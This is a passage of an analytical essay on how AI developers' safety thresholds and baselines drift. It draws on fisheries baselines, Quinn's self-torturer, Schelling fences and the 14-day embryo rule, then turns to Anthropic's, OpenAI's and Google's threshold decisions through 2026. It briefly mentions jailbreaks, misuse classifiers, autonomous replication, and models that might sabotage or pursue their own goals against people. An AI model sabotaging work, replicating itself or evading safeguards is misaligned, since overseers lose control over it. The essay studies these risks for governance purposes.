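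Under the current policy, competitors can also give Anthropic a reason to be more cautious. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can make a strong case for that model's safety, it will delay its own models until it can do the same. This commitment doesn't apply if even one of those rivals is careless, which under the 2024 clause could be enough to let Anthropic lower its safeguards.

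OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, with conditions meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Before adjusting its own requirements, the company must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

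These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming as careless as the least careful company, but they might let it come close. The required announcement would also be useful evidence of a slippery slope, because OpenAI would have to admit that it made the change because of a rival's release. The company's planned rewrite of the framework may alter or remove the clause.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but still allowed for lower security if other public models were similarly capable and less secure.

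In the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google also considers competitors' models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. The framework does not list this consideration among those for judging deployment safeguards for models that could automate AI research. That distinction makes sense if Williams and colleagues are right that the argument is especially weak for loss of control.

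### How people lose track of a baseline

A baseline can also move without anybody deciding to move it. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a pattern he called shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured losses only from that point. One of his examples was a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the waters between Denmark and Sweden. Those waters later had no bluefin.

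Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea of shifting baselines in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest. The same shift could happen at an AI company within a few years, as new staff take for granted abilities that alarmed their colleagues in 2023.

People's categories can shift within an hour. In a 2018 study, David Levari and colleagues showed volunteers 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue end of the range stayed at half for one group but fell to 6 percent for the other, whose volunteers began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did this even when the researchers warned them about the change. The researchers found similar shifts in judgments of threatening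 faces and unethical research proposals. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, volunteers called fewer shades blue.

If these results carry over to AI, people may call fewer models risky as risky models become common. They may also start to worry about milder problems as serious failures become rare. Judging dots is much simpler than judging AI models, though.

Discussions of AI safety show some evidence of the second kind of drift. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compare current usage with the traditional definition in safety science. They argue that "safety" has spread to new kinds of problem, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and to less severe ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They take no position on whether this is progress. A wider definition could make newer models look less safe than older ones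 that behaved the same way, but it could also include harms that the old definition missed.

### Dated baselines

A developer can keep its baseline from moving by giving it a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper by Michael Chen and Jide Alaga, reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies were inconsistent about whether they compared a model with a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers specify which baseline they use and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

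Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy uses a baseline from a past date in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A new model can therefore meet the threshold even if last year's model could already do most of the work.

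OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats is also dated, and the company kept it in its May 2026 companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

A more recent OpenAI proposal would limit how far future systems can exceed human abilities, and would adjust the limits as human capabilities grow and confidence in safety improves, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If people become more capable mainly because they use AI, the limits would rise along with the technology they are supposed to restrain. Measuring human abilities without AI assistance would avoid this.

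The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. It also objects that real threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. The first objection applies more to rules about when to stop than to measurement. A company can report how much risk has grown since 2023 and still argue that releasing its model is better than leaving the market to others. The debate is then about the whole increase, which a comparison with a competitor's model from last month would hide.

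A date also helps only if it survives revisions. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, the companies' own accounts did not identify 64 percent of the material changes. They missed 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. An AI system did the first round of coding and only the author checked it by hand, so the exact figures are uncertain. A company could publish a marked-up copy of each revision, as Anthropic has done since version 2.2, so that readers can see whether a date has changed.

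The harder problem is that an old baseline becomes difficult to measure. To test a model against the tools of 2021, researchers need a comparison group that works without AI. But search engines now give AI-written answers, many web pages contain AI-generated text, and today's novices may have spent years learning from chatbots. If the comparison group does better than novices would have in 2021, the study will underestimate how much AI has added. Cheaper laboratory equipment creates a separate problem because it has increased the danger since 2021 without any help from AI.

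Alternatively, developers could compare each model with the one before and multiply the results, as statisticians do when they link yearly price changes into a long-run index. This keeps every comparison recent, but small errors accumulate. If each comparison understates the new level of risk by 2 percent, the estimate will be about a third too low after twenty models. Developers would still need to compare new models directly with the original baseline occasionally. They could make this easier by preserving an early model, the test questions and the comparison group's full answers, so that later graders can mark old and new work side by side without knowing which is which.

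## Steps too small to refuse, and the case for fixed lines

Keeping the original baseline in view helps only if people act on it. Someone can know exactly how far a series of small steps has gone and how it will end, yet still seem to have a good reason to take the next one. The philosopher Warren Quinn posed this problem in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990).

Quinn imagines a man who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000. He can never turn it down. The current rises so little each time that he cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings. But at 1,000 he would be in so much pain, for the rest of his life, that he would gladly return all $10 million to be rid of the device. He knows this because at the start of each week he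 may try any setting before the dial goes back to where it was.

The puzzle depends on three premises. At every setting, he prefers the next one, because it feels the same and pays $10,000. He also prefers having no pain and no money to having the pain and the money at 1,000. Finally, neither preference seems irrational. Yet if he acts on the first preference every week, he ends up at 1,000, which he likes less than where he started.

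Quinn thought most people were in a similar position. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he points out that one more bite of food gives pleasure and won't make us look fatter, but very many bites will.

### Whether some turn must do harm

One reply is that the turns cannot all be harmless. In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest letting the man try the settings many times, in different orders, and describe how each one feels. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time. For the next setting, the figures might be 96 and 4 percent. He would not notice the difference on any one try, but his record would be evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average. At some point, the extra pain would no longer be worth $10,000.

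Simple arithmetic supports this reply, provided that pain and money can be measured on the same scale. Suppose each payment is worth 5 units to him, the first turn adds 0.01 units of pain, the second adds 0.02, and so on. Turn 500 adds 5 units of pain, which equals the value of the payment, so he should stop there. By turn 1,000, he has 5,005 units of pain and only 5,000 units of benefit, so he would pay to go back to the start. If he compared each setting only with 0, he could reach 999 before noticing anything wrong, although he would have been much better off stopping at 500.

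In practice, he would not know these numbers. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that the puzzle is a practical version of the heap-of-sand paradox. Some turn is not worth taking, but it is vague which one, and the man still has to decide each week.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, are not satisfied with this. They imagine Barry, whose bad back already hurts as much as the dial would at one of its higher settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Accepting seems reasonable, whatever his level of pain. But if turning the dial at that level is a bad bargain, the injection should be one too. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that it matters whether a choice is part of a series.

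They also give an example in which no step stands out. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. The smoker then faces the same tradeoff every time, so if the first cigarette is worth smoking, the ten-thousandth is too. A theory that evaluates each cigarette separately seems to allow only two policies, never smoking or never stopping.

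Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, considers a version in which 1,000 people each decide whether to raise a machine by one level, and a single victim suffers the total effect. Each of them might say that one level makes no difference to the victim. Elga answers by comparing two lotteries. In the first, a random draw gives the victim a level from 0 to 999, and in the second, a level from 1 to 1,000. The second raises every possible result by one level, so it should be no worse than the first if a single level never makes things worse. But both lotteries give the same chance of each level from 1 to 999. The second replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort with the same chance of the worst discomfort, so it is clearly worse. People who defend their own small contribution therefore cannot hold both that no single level ever does harm and that a harmless act is always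 permissible.

### Planning where to stop

Quinn answers that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. To find one, he can compare settings that are far enough apart to feel different, such as every fiftieth. If he prefers 300 to every earlier setting on that list, but 350 is worse than one of them, he should plan to stop at 300.

He has difficulty stopping at 300 because 301 feels the same and still pays $10,000. According to *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the prevailing theory of rational choice does not let him give up something he would prefer, all things considered. Quinn therefore thought the theory needed to change. He held that a reasonable plan that correctly anticipated the facts remains binding unless new information justifies revising it.

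Tenenbaum and Raffman argue, without relying on a plan, that the self-torturer may refuse the money in a given week even though accepting looks better. They compare avoiding pain to writing a book, which takes many hours of work, though no particular hour is essential. Similarly, the self-torturer has to refuse at some point, but not in any particular week. If he never refuses, his mistake is in the whole pattern of choices.

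White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both answers incomplete. Tenenbaum and Raffman don't explain when the man may turn down a better offer for the sake of a vague project. By similar reasoning, a writer might stay at her desk beside a leaking nuclear plant because writing is part of finishing a book. Quinn's answer doesn't cover a man who obviously went wrong but broke no plan, because he never made one. He always assumed he would stop in time, and he ended up at 1,000.

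White proposes that the self-torturer should take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he actually made a plan. The exception is when circumstances have changed in ways he could not have foreseen. This exception helps in judging AI companies that revise their thresholds. A developer has learned something new if it discovers that its test does not measure the danger, but it has learned much less if it finds a rival catching up and it expected competition when it set the threshold.

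### Changes too small to fight

Unlike the self-torturer, who pays full attention to every turn, people in Volokh's small change tolerance let a series of changes through because they pay little attention to each one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)* introduces the idea with the story of a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in cold water while someone slowly heats it to boiling. In fact, a healthy frog will try to escape as the water gets uncomfortably warm. Volokh says he has not checked the story and uses it only as a metaphor.

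His example is a ban on .50-caliber rifles. Few people own one, and nobody claims the ban would greatly affect gun rights or gun crime. Most voters would not care, because they have limited time for politics and would rather spend it on large changes. Journalists make this apathy worse because they prefer novelty and give little coverage to the sixth or seventh step in a series.

People may also defer to institutions they usually trust instead of investigating, which makes sense when little seems to be at stake. This deference helps small changes that those institutions support and hinders the ones they oppose.

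A third reason is that people do not want to seem extreme or petty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist* explains that a voter who judges candidates by their position on one rare rifle can look like a fanatic, so people who want to be seen as moderate let the matter go. If supporters of the change don't mind looking fanatical, they will push harder than opponents resist. Legislators and judges also compromise more readily on small matters to get what they want elsewhere.

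Small steps do not always help the side that wants change. Volokh notes that people who oppose every tax increase may put up more resistance to ten increases of 2 percentage points than to one increase of 20. Supporters can also lose enthusiasm if each change achieves little.

Volokh's voters might oppose the first step if they paid more attention and saw where the series was going, but the self-torturer already sees this and needs a reason to refuse an offer that looks good. Volokh suggests that people who fear a slippery slope could oppose even small changes in that area unless the benefits are very large. This rule could work for both problems, but it would also block many changes that would not lead to worse ones.

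### Ten releases instead of one

Suppose a developer tests how much of a dangerous laboratory procedure novices can complete with its model's help. Novices complete 20 percent with the current model, and the developer expects that figure to reach 70 percent within two years. A single release that raised it by 50 points would alarm almost everyone. The developer instead makes ten releases, each adding 5 points.

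The company's directors could read every report carefully and still approve all ten releases. Each release brings revenue and helps medical researchers, and 5 points seems little to accept in return. Small change tolerance is more likely outside the boardroom. Reporters write about the first release but lose interest by the seventh. Busy employees trust the safety team's approval, and an engineer who objects to the sixth release after accepting five may look petty.

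The comparison with the self-torturer is imperfect. A developer can learn from each release and withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, whereas the self-torturer can never turn the dial down. He can try the worst setting for a few minutes, but nobody can safely try out a world in which novices can make biological weapons. He also suffers the pain himself, so Elga's version with 1,000 contributors is a closer match when several developers release models and most of the risk falls on other people.

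A threshold between two of the steps can stop the sequence. If the developer has promised to wait for stronger safeguards at 48 percent, it can make five releases and reach 45 percent, but the sixth would take it to 50. It has to compare that model with the 48 percent threshold, so the small gain over the previous model no longer matters. Smaller steps wouldn't get the developer past the threshold either. If each release added 1 point, the twenty-eighth would reach it.

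Now suppose the threshold is "meaningful help to novices". At 50 percent, a manager can argue that 45 percent was not meaningful and that 5 more points hardly change anything. The manager can make the same argument at 55 percent. A cautious employee could equally have called the first release meaningful, so the staff may have to negotiate every release, and those in favor can point to a deadline and revenue.

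People can still argue over an exact threshold because tests have errors. If a result can be wrong by 4 points either way, a model that scores 45 percent may really be at 49. The developer could decide in advance to treat the threshold as crossed whenever the range of error reaches 48, which in this case would stop it at the fifth release. A test can also measure the wrong thing, while a vague phrase at least describes what people fear. A policy could therefore use a phrase to explain the threshold's purpose and a test result to trigger the safeguards. Staff could then replace a bad test without reconsidering whether the company needs a limit.

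### Focal points and Schelling fences

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 why an exact line can be useful even if it has no special merit. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. It was no better than other places, but each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, and he thought focal points also explained some limits in war. Enemies can easily keep to a rule of "no gas" without negotiating, but "some gas" leaves them to disagree about how much, where and when.

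In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander applies this idea to slopes. He imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi might accept five pills, since with 95 percent of his pacifism he would still be safe and could give $5 million to charity. But after five pills he is slightly less of a pacifist and is willing to go down to 90 percent, and at 90 he is willing to go down to 85. Unlike the self-torturer, whose preferences stay the same, Gandhi changes with each pill, so he cannot rely on his later self to keep to the original plan.

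Alexander's solution is a Schelling fence, a focal point that people credibly commit in advance to defend. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. An AI company can change in a similar way as cautious employees leave and new ones join. An outside body that could penalize the company for crossing its own line would play the role of Gandhi's friend.

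A fence also changes what people compare. Alexander describes playing a computer game on a work night. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth the lost sleep, and at 12:10 they seem worth it again. But if he has committed to stopping at midnight, he compares stopping with giving up the only line he is likely to keep and probably playing all night.

Fixed lines can also help a coalition stay united. Alexander imagines a country where 49 percent of people are atheists who hate religion and each of 51 small religions has 1 percent. The believers have a majority together, but if they let the atheists ban three unpopular religions, the remaining believers make up 48 percent of the original population and can no longer protect themselves. They do better to defend every religion's right to exist, even the ones they dislike. People worried about AI also disagree about which dangers matter most and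 how much risk is too much. They may achieve more by defending one imperfect threshold together than by each holding out for a better one.

A fixed line can survive an exception. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban unpopular opinions in general, perhaps because the exception has itself become a familiar line.

### Why a line that could have been elsewhere can still bind

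It is fair to ask why anyone should obey a line that could just as well have been somewhere else. A developer might say that if 48 percent was arbitrary, 50 percent is just as good.

But the same is true of 52 percent, so this argument can never justify stopping at the new line either. A voting age of 18 is also arbitrary, since people do not become wiser on their birthday. Countries still need some age, and a known one prevents officials from deciding case by case who is mature enough to vote. The line has authority because people have agreed on it and relied on it.

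The exact position of the line can also be arbitrary even if the range it falls in is not. The self-torturer may have no reason to choose 300 over 301, but he has excellent reasons to choose either over 800. Similarly, the developer may have no strong reason to prefer 48 percent to 50, but it has very strong reasons to prefer either to 70. A fixed line stops some harmless things just above it and allows some harmful things just below it, so people should be willing to move it when they have a reason that favors the new position in particular. They should be suspicious of a reason that would work equally well wherever the line was.

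### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's limit on embryo research is a good test of a fixed line because it addresses the slope in Williams's example about embryo experiments. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. Researchers may not grow a human embryo for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that happens sooner. The streak is a band of cells that shows where the body's main axis will form. Many other countries adopted the same limit.

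Warnock freely admitted that the number 14 was arbitrary, according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. She wanted a clear limit that people could check, and "everyone can count up to 14".

For decades, the 14-day limit barely constrained researchers because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States came within a day or two of it and ended their experiments to comply. By June 2026, scientists were destroying embryos at 14 days because the law required it rather than because their techniques failed, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body.

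Pressure to change the rule grew soon after scientists approached the 14-day limit. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, which publishes guidelines for scientists worldwide, had listed growing embryos beyond 14 days as prohibited. In 2021, it removed this research from the prohibited list and called for public discussion. The new guidelines allowed a specialist review to consider such research where it was legal and had broad public support.

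In November 2024, Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to study human embryos for up to 28 days (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). It said researchers were increasingly able to keep embryos alive beyond 14 days, which could provide valuable information. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, has said that being able to do something is not reason enough to change the law, but does require people to ask whether they should (*HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*).

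The Nuffield Council began its own review in early 2025 and in 2026 brought together about 110 members of the public to discuss the rule. In a House of Lords debate that June, one member suggested letting ministers extend the limit through secondary legislation, which gets less scrutiny than a new act (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On December 8, the Nuffield Council recommended a new maximum of 30 days. This would let scientists study how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes, and how organs begin to form. Researchers would have to justify a specific time limit for each project beyond 14 days, and the regulator would enforce it. The legal limit is still 14 days, and only Parliament can change it.

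Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics, doubts that the rule was ever a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she says the rule barely restricted scientists while they could not reach its limit, and that they began calling for an extension once it seemed they could. She adds that the scientists promising medical benefits also stand to gain most directly. In the same collection, the researcher Norah Fogarty argues that scientists need to study the stages at which miscarriages and congenital conditions arise, and that the public supports this work.

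The 14-day limit may have had some effect even before scientists reached it. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favors an extension, says it discourages projects that even come close to 14 days. But the ten years since 2016 are much better evidence of the law's strength than the 26 years before, when nobody was able to break it. Since 2016, scientists have had a reason to continue past the limit and have still stopped.

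Who controlled the line seems to have mattered. The scientists' own society dropped its prohibition five years after the first cultures approached 14 days, while the limit in British law has lasted at least ten years. Breaking that law is a crime, and the people who would benefit from an extension cannot grant it themselves. This is only one comparison, and the society left national laws in place, but it suggests that a developer's own threshold will be easier to move than one set by law.

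Whether the 1990 law created a slippery slope depends on what it is compared with. If Parliament had banned embryo research entirely, British scientists could not have learned to grow embryos for 13 days, and nobody would now be proposing 30. With no limit at all, some laboratories would probably have passed 14 days already. Compared with having no limit, the 14-day line delayed longer experiments by at least ten years and allowed time for a public debate.

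White's rule helps in judging the proposed extension. Warnock's committee could foresee that scientists might one day grow embryos to day 14, since a limit nobody could reach would have been pointless. Reaching the limit is therefore a poor reason to move it. New evidence about what research between days 14 and 30 could achieve is a better reason, if the committee could not have anticipated it. If Parliament chooses 30 days, it could write down what would justify going further while no laboratory can yet reach that limit and nobody has an experiment waiting.

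AI companies had a similar opportunity when they wrote their first thresholds in 2023, because their models were still well short of most of them. Keeping those promises was easy at first, and the thresholds weren't really tested until a model came close enough to one to delay a release.

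## What happened when AI models reached their thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. On May 22, it released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any model before. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, kept the older safeguards.

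Anthropic acted because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. Its managers could have used the unclear results as an excuse to do nothing, arguing that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous. Releasing it on that basis would have been a typical step A.

Anthropic could do this partly because it had published a nonbinding plan for its ASL-3 safeguards seven months earlier, in October 2024. Under the plan, classifiers would score each answer while the model was still writing it. A cheap AI model would scan conversations for misuse and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. When somebody found a new jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), staff would patch it and retrain the classifiers.

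### An amendment eight days earlier

ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect the model's weights from theft, but on May 14 the company narrowed this requirement. Until then, the security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very skilled employee working secretly for a foreign government. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders, including a skilled engineer who decided on her own to copy the weights.

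The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the reasons. The biological danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, and a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk.

The point about jailbreaks is sensible, but the one about numbers is weaker, because a single thief is enough if she publishes the weights. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote and did not say whether it could have met the older standard by May 22.

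The timing is the best evidence for a slippery slope. Anthropic dropped the requirement days before it applied, which suggests that the deadline was part of the reason. Dropping it six months earlier would have looked like correcting a mistake.

The four tests for telling a slope from a trend give the critic less support. Suppose step A is the amendment and outcome B is a later release with weaker biological safeguards than the policy promised. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, B had still not happened more than fifteen months after A. The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and it gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable. In cybersecurity,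 where the model had improved, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests.

Anthropic also does not cite the amendment in its changelog as a reason for any later revision. It could reverse the amendment fairly easily, since its October 2024 plan already included a program against insider threats and a rule that more than one person must authorize access to the model weights.

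However, a safeguard can remain in the policy without working. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because it discovered the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, though the new rating was no higher than "low". The gap is poor evidence of a slippery slope because nobody had decided to accept it, but it did leave users with less protection than Anthropic believed they had.

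### The first crossings at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reached the same point two months after Anthropic. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology under its Preparedness Framework. ChatGPT agent was the first model to get that rating. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards anyway.

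That spring, Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved so much at helping with cyberattacks that it passed an "early warning alert threshold", according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. This alert comes before the real threshold, so passing it did not require Google to hold the model back.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI responded to an uncertain result by adding protection. OpenAI had just watched Anthropic do this, so the two successes are not independent. Releasing a model with added protection also costs much less than canceling the release. Each company could sell its new model on the planned date if it accepted the expense of the classifiers and some complaints from biologists.

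The next biological threshold, which concerns models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, will be harder to apply. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Experts used the model on demanding research tasks, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. On the virus task, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle errors of judgment.

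Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. But he objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have counted as reaching it, and he doubts that this method will detect when a model does. If the estimate rises to 25 days with the next model, Anthropic can again call that model a moderate improvement on the last.

### How the AI research threshold moved

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed far more than its biological ones. Its first policy had no threshold for AI research, but it had one for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching that threshold would have triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require stronger safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would only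 prompt more testing, and added a threshold for AI research.

| Date | Version | What counts as reaching the AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: a model can dramatically speed up progress |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | A model can compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
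| April 2026 | 3.1 | As before, but Anthropic specifies that it means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, AI plausibly explains much of it, and further acceleration seems likely |

Under the policy's other criterion, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, meaning up to five times what the staff cost.

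The lower level from March 2025 was the first to become hard to rule out. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a report on the risk that Anthropic's own models might act against people's interests, as practice for what the policy would require once a model reached the next threshold. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. On February 10, 2026, the company determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

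METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from April 2026, shows how subjective the thresholds were. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

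Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic wrote to these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The company also stated that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees. But the company followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have contacted an employee who had answered "unlikely" by mistake. Employees could also see from the survey's title which safety level was at stake. The lowest option, "Unlikely", covered anything below 50 percent, so the result would have looked the same if all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent.

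METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It also thought that asking only about full automation was too narrow, because AI could speed up progress enormously by running every experiment while people still chose the overall direction. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

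### A single, higher threshold

On February 24, Anthropic removed the lower level, two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule that level out. Version 3.0 kept one threshold, which GovAI identifies as the company's earlier definition of the higher level.

This is the clearest case of a company moving a threshold just as its models approached it. Anthropic had a real problem, because a survey of 16 colleagues is a bad way to make an important decision. But it could have built a better test, or treated the threshold as crossed, as it had done with Opus 4. Instead it removed the level, which was the only one of the three options that left it with less to do.

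Under the old wording, once a model reached the lower level, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing dangers from a model that pursued its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them. Version 3.0 kept part of that duty. It added a separate category for models that people rely on heavily and that might carry out sabotage. Anthropic promises to describe these models' abilities, their behavior and its own monitoring in its Risk Reports, which is less demanding than having to show that the risk is under control.

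Anthropic now writes in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder requirements. The lower level was an earlier threshold of this kind.

The revisions that followed were smaller. In version 3.0, Anthropic had measured progress against a baseline of 2018 to 2024. By version 3.4, it compared the current rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The new baseline cannot rise as AI speeds up research, because it excludes AI's contribution. But it is stricter than the old one if Anthropic's best years were faster than the average for 2018 to 2024.

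Version 3.4 also made clear that a company has not reached the threshold if AI does a great deal for research but overall progress is steady. Suppose a company's models gained at most 10 points a year on some index before AI helped. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so the gain would now be 6 points without AI, but AI tools double it to 12. The company has not reached the threshold, because that would take a gain of 20 points, twice the fastest rate before AI helped.

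Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady rate may stay steady. That makes sense for a threshold about speed, but such a threshold doesn't cover the danger that people lose track of research they no longer do themselves. That danger could be nearly as serious at 12 points a year as at 20.

### A result of 1.97

In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models as of July 15, in which it estimated that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

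METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that calling this "roughly two" would have told readers more than calling it less than two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR found on November 5 that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not.

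The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so an exact number did not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. If Anthropic had decided in advance to treat the threshold as crossed once the estimate's margin of error included 2, it would have had to do so in August.

Others thought the answer was already clear in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra, who works at METR. She wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the policy and METR's study of acceleration at the company.

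### The announcement of November 10

On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in an amended filing for its public share offering that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

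The two statements are compatible. A system card covers one model, and Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. METR (2026) had tested an early version in September and also thought, with some uncertainty, that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The rate of progress describes a series of models, and the policy lets Anthropic act on a rate it expects as well as one it has observed. Even so, Mowshowitz objected to the system card's conclusion because METR had published its estimate of a near doubling only days before.

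Acting on expectations has a practical advantage, because a company that waits for test scores to show that progress has doubled will always act after the research behind those scores is finished. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and on November 2 it added that this had happened before.

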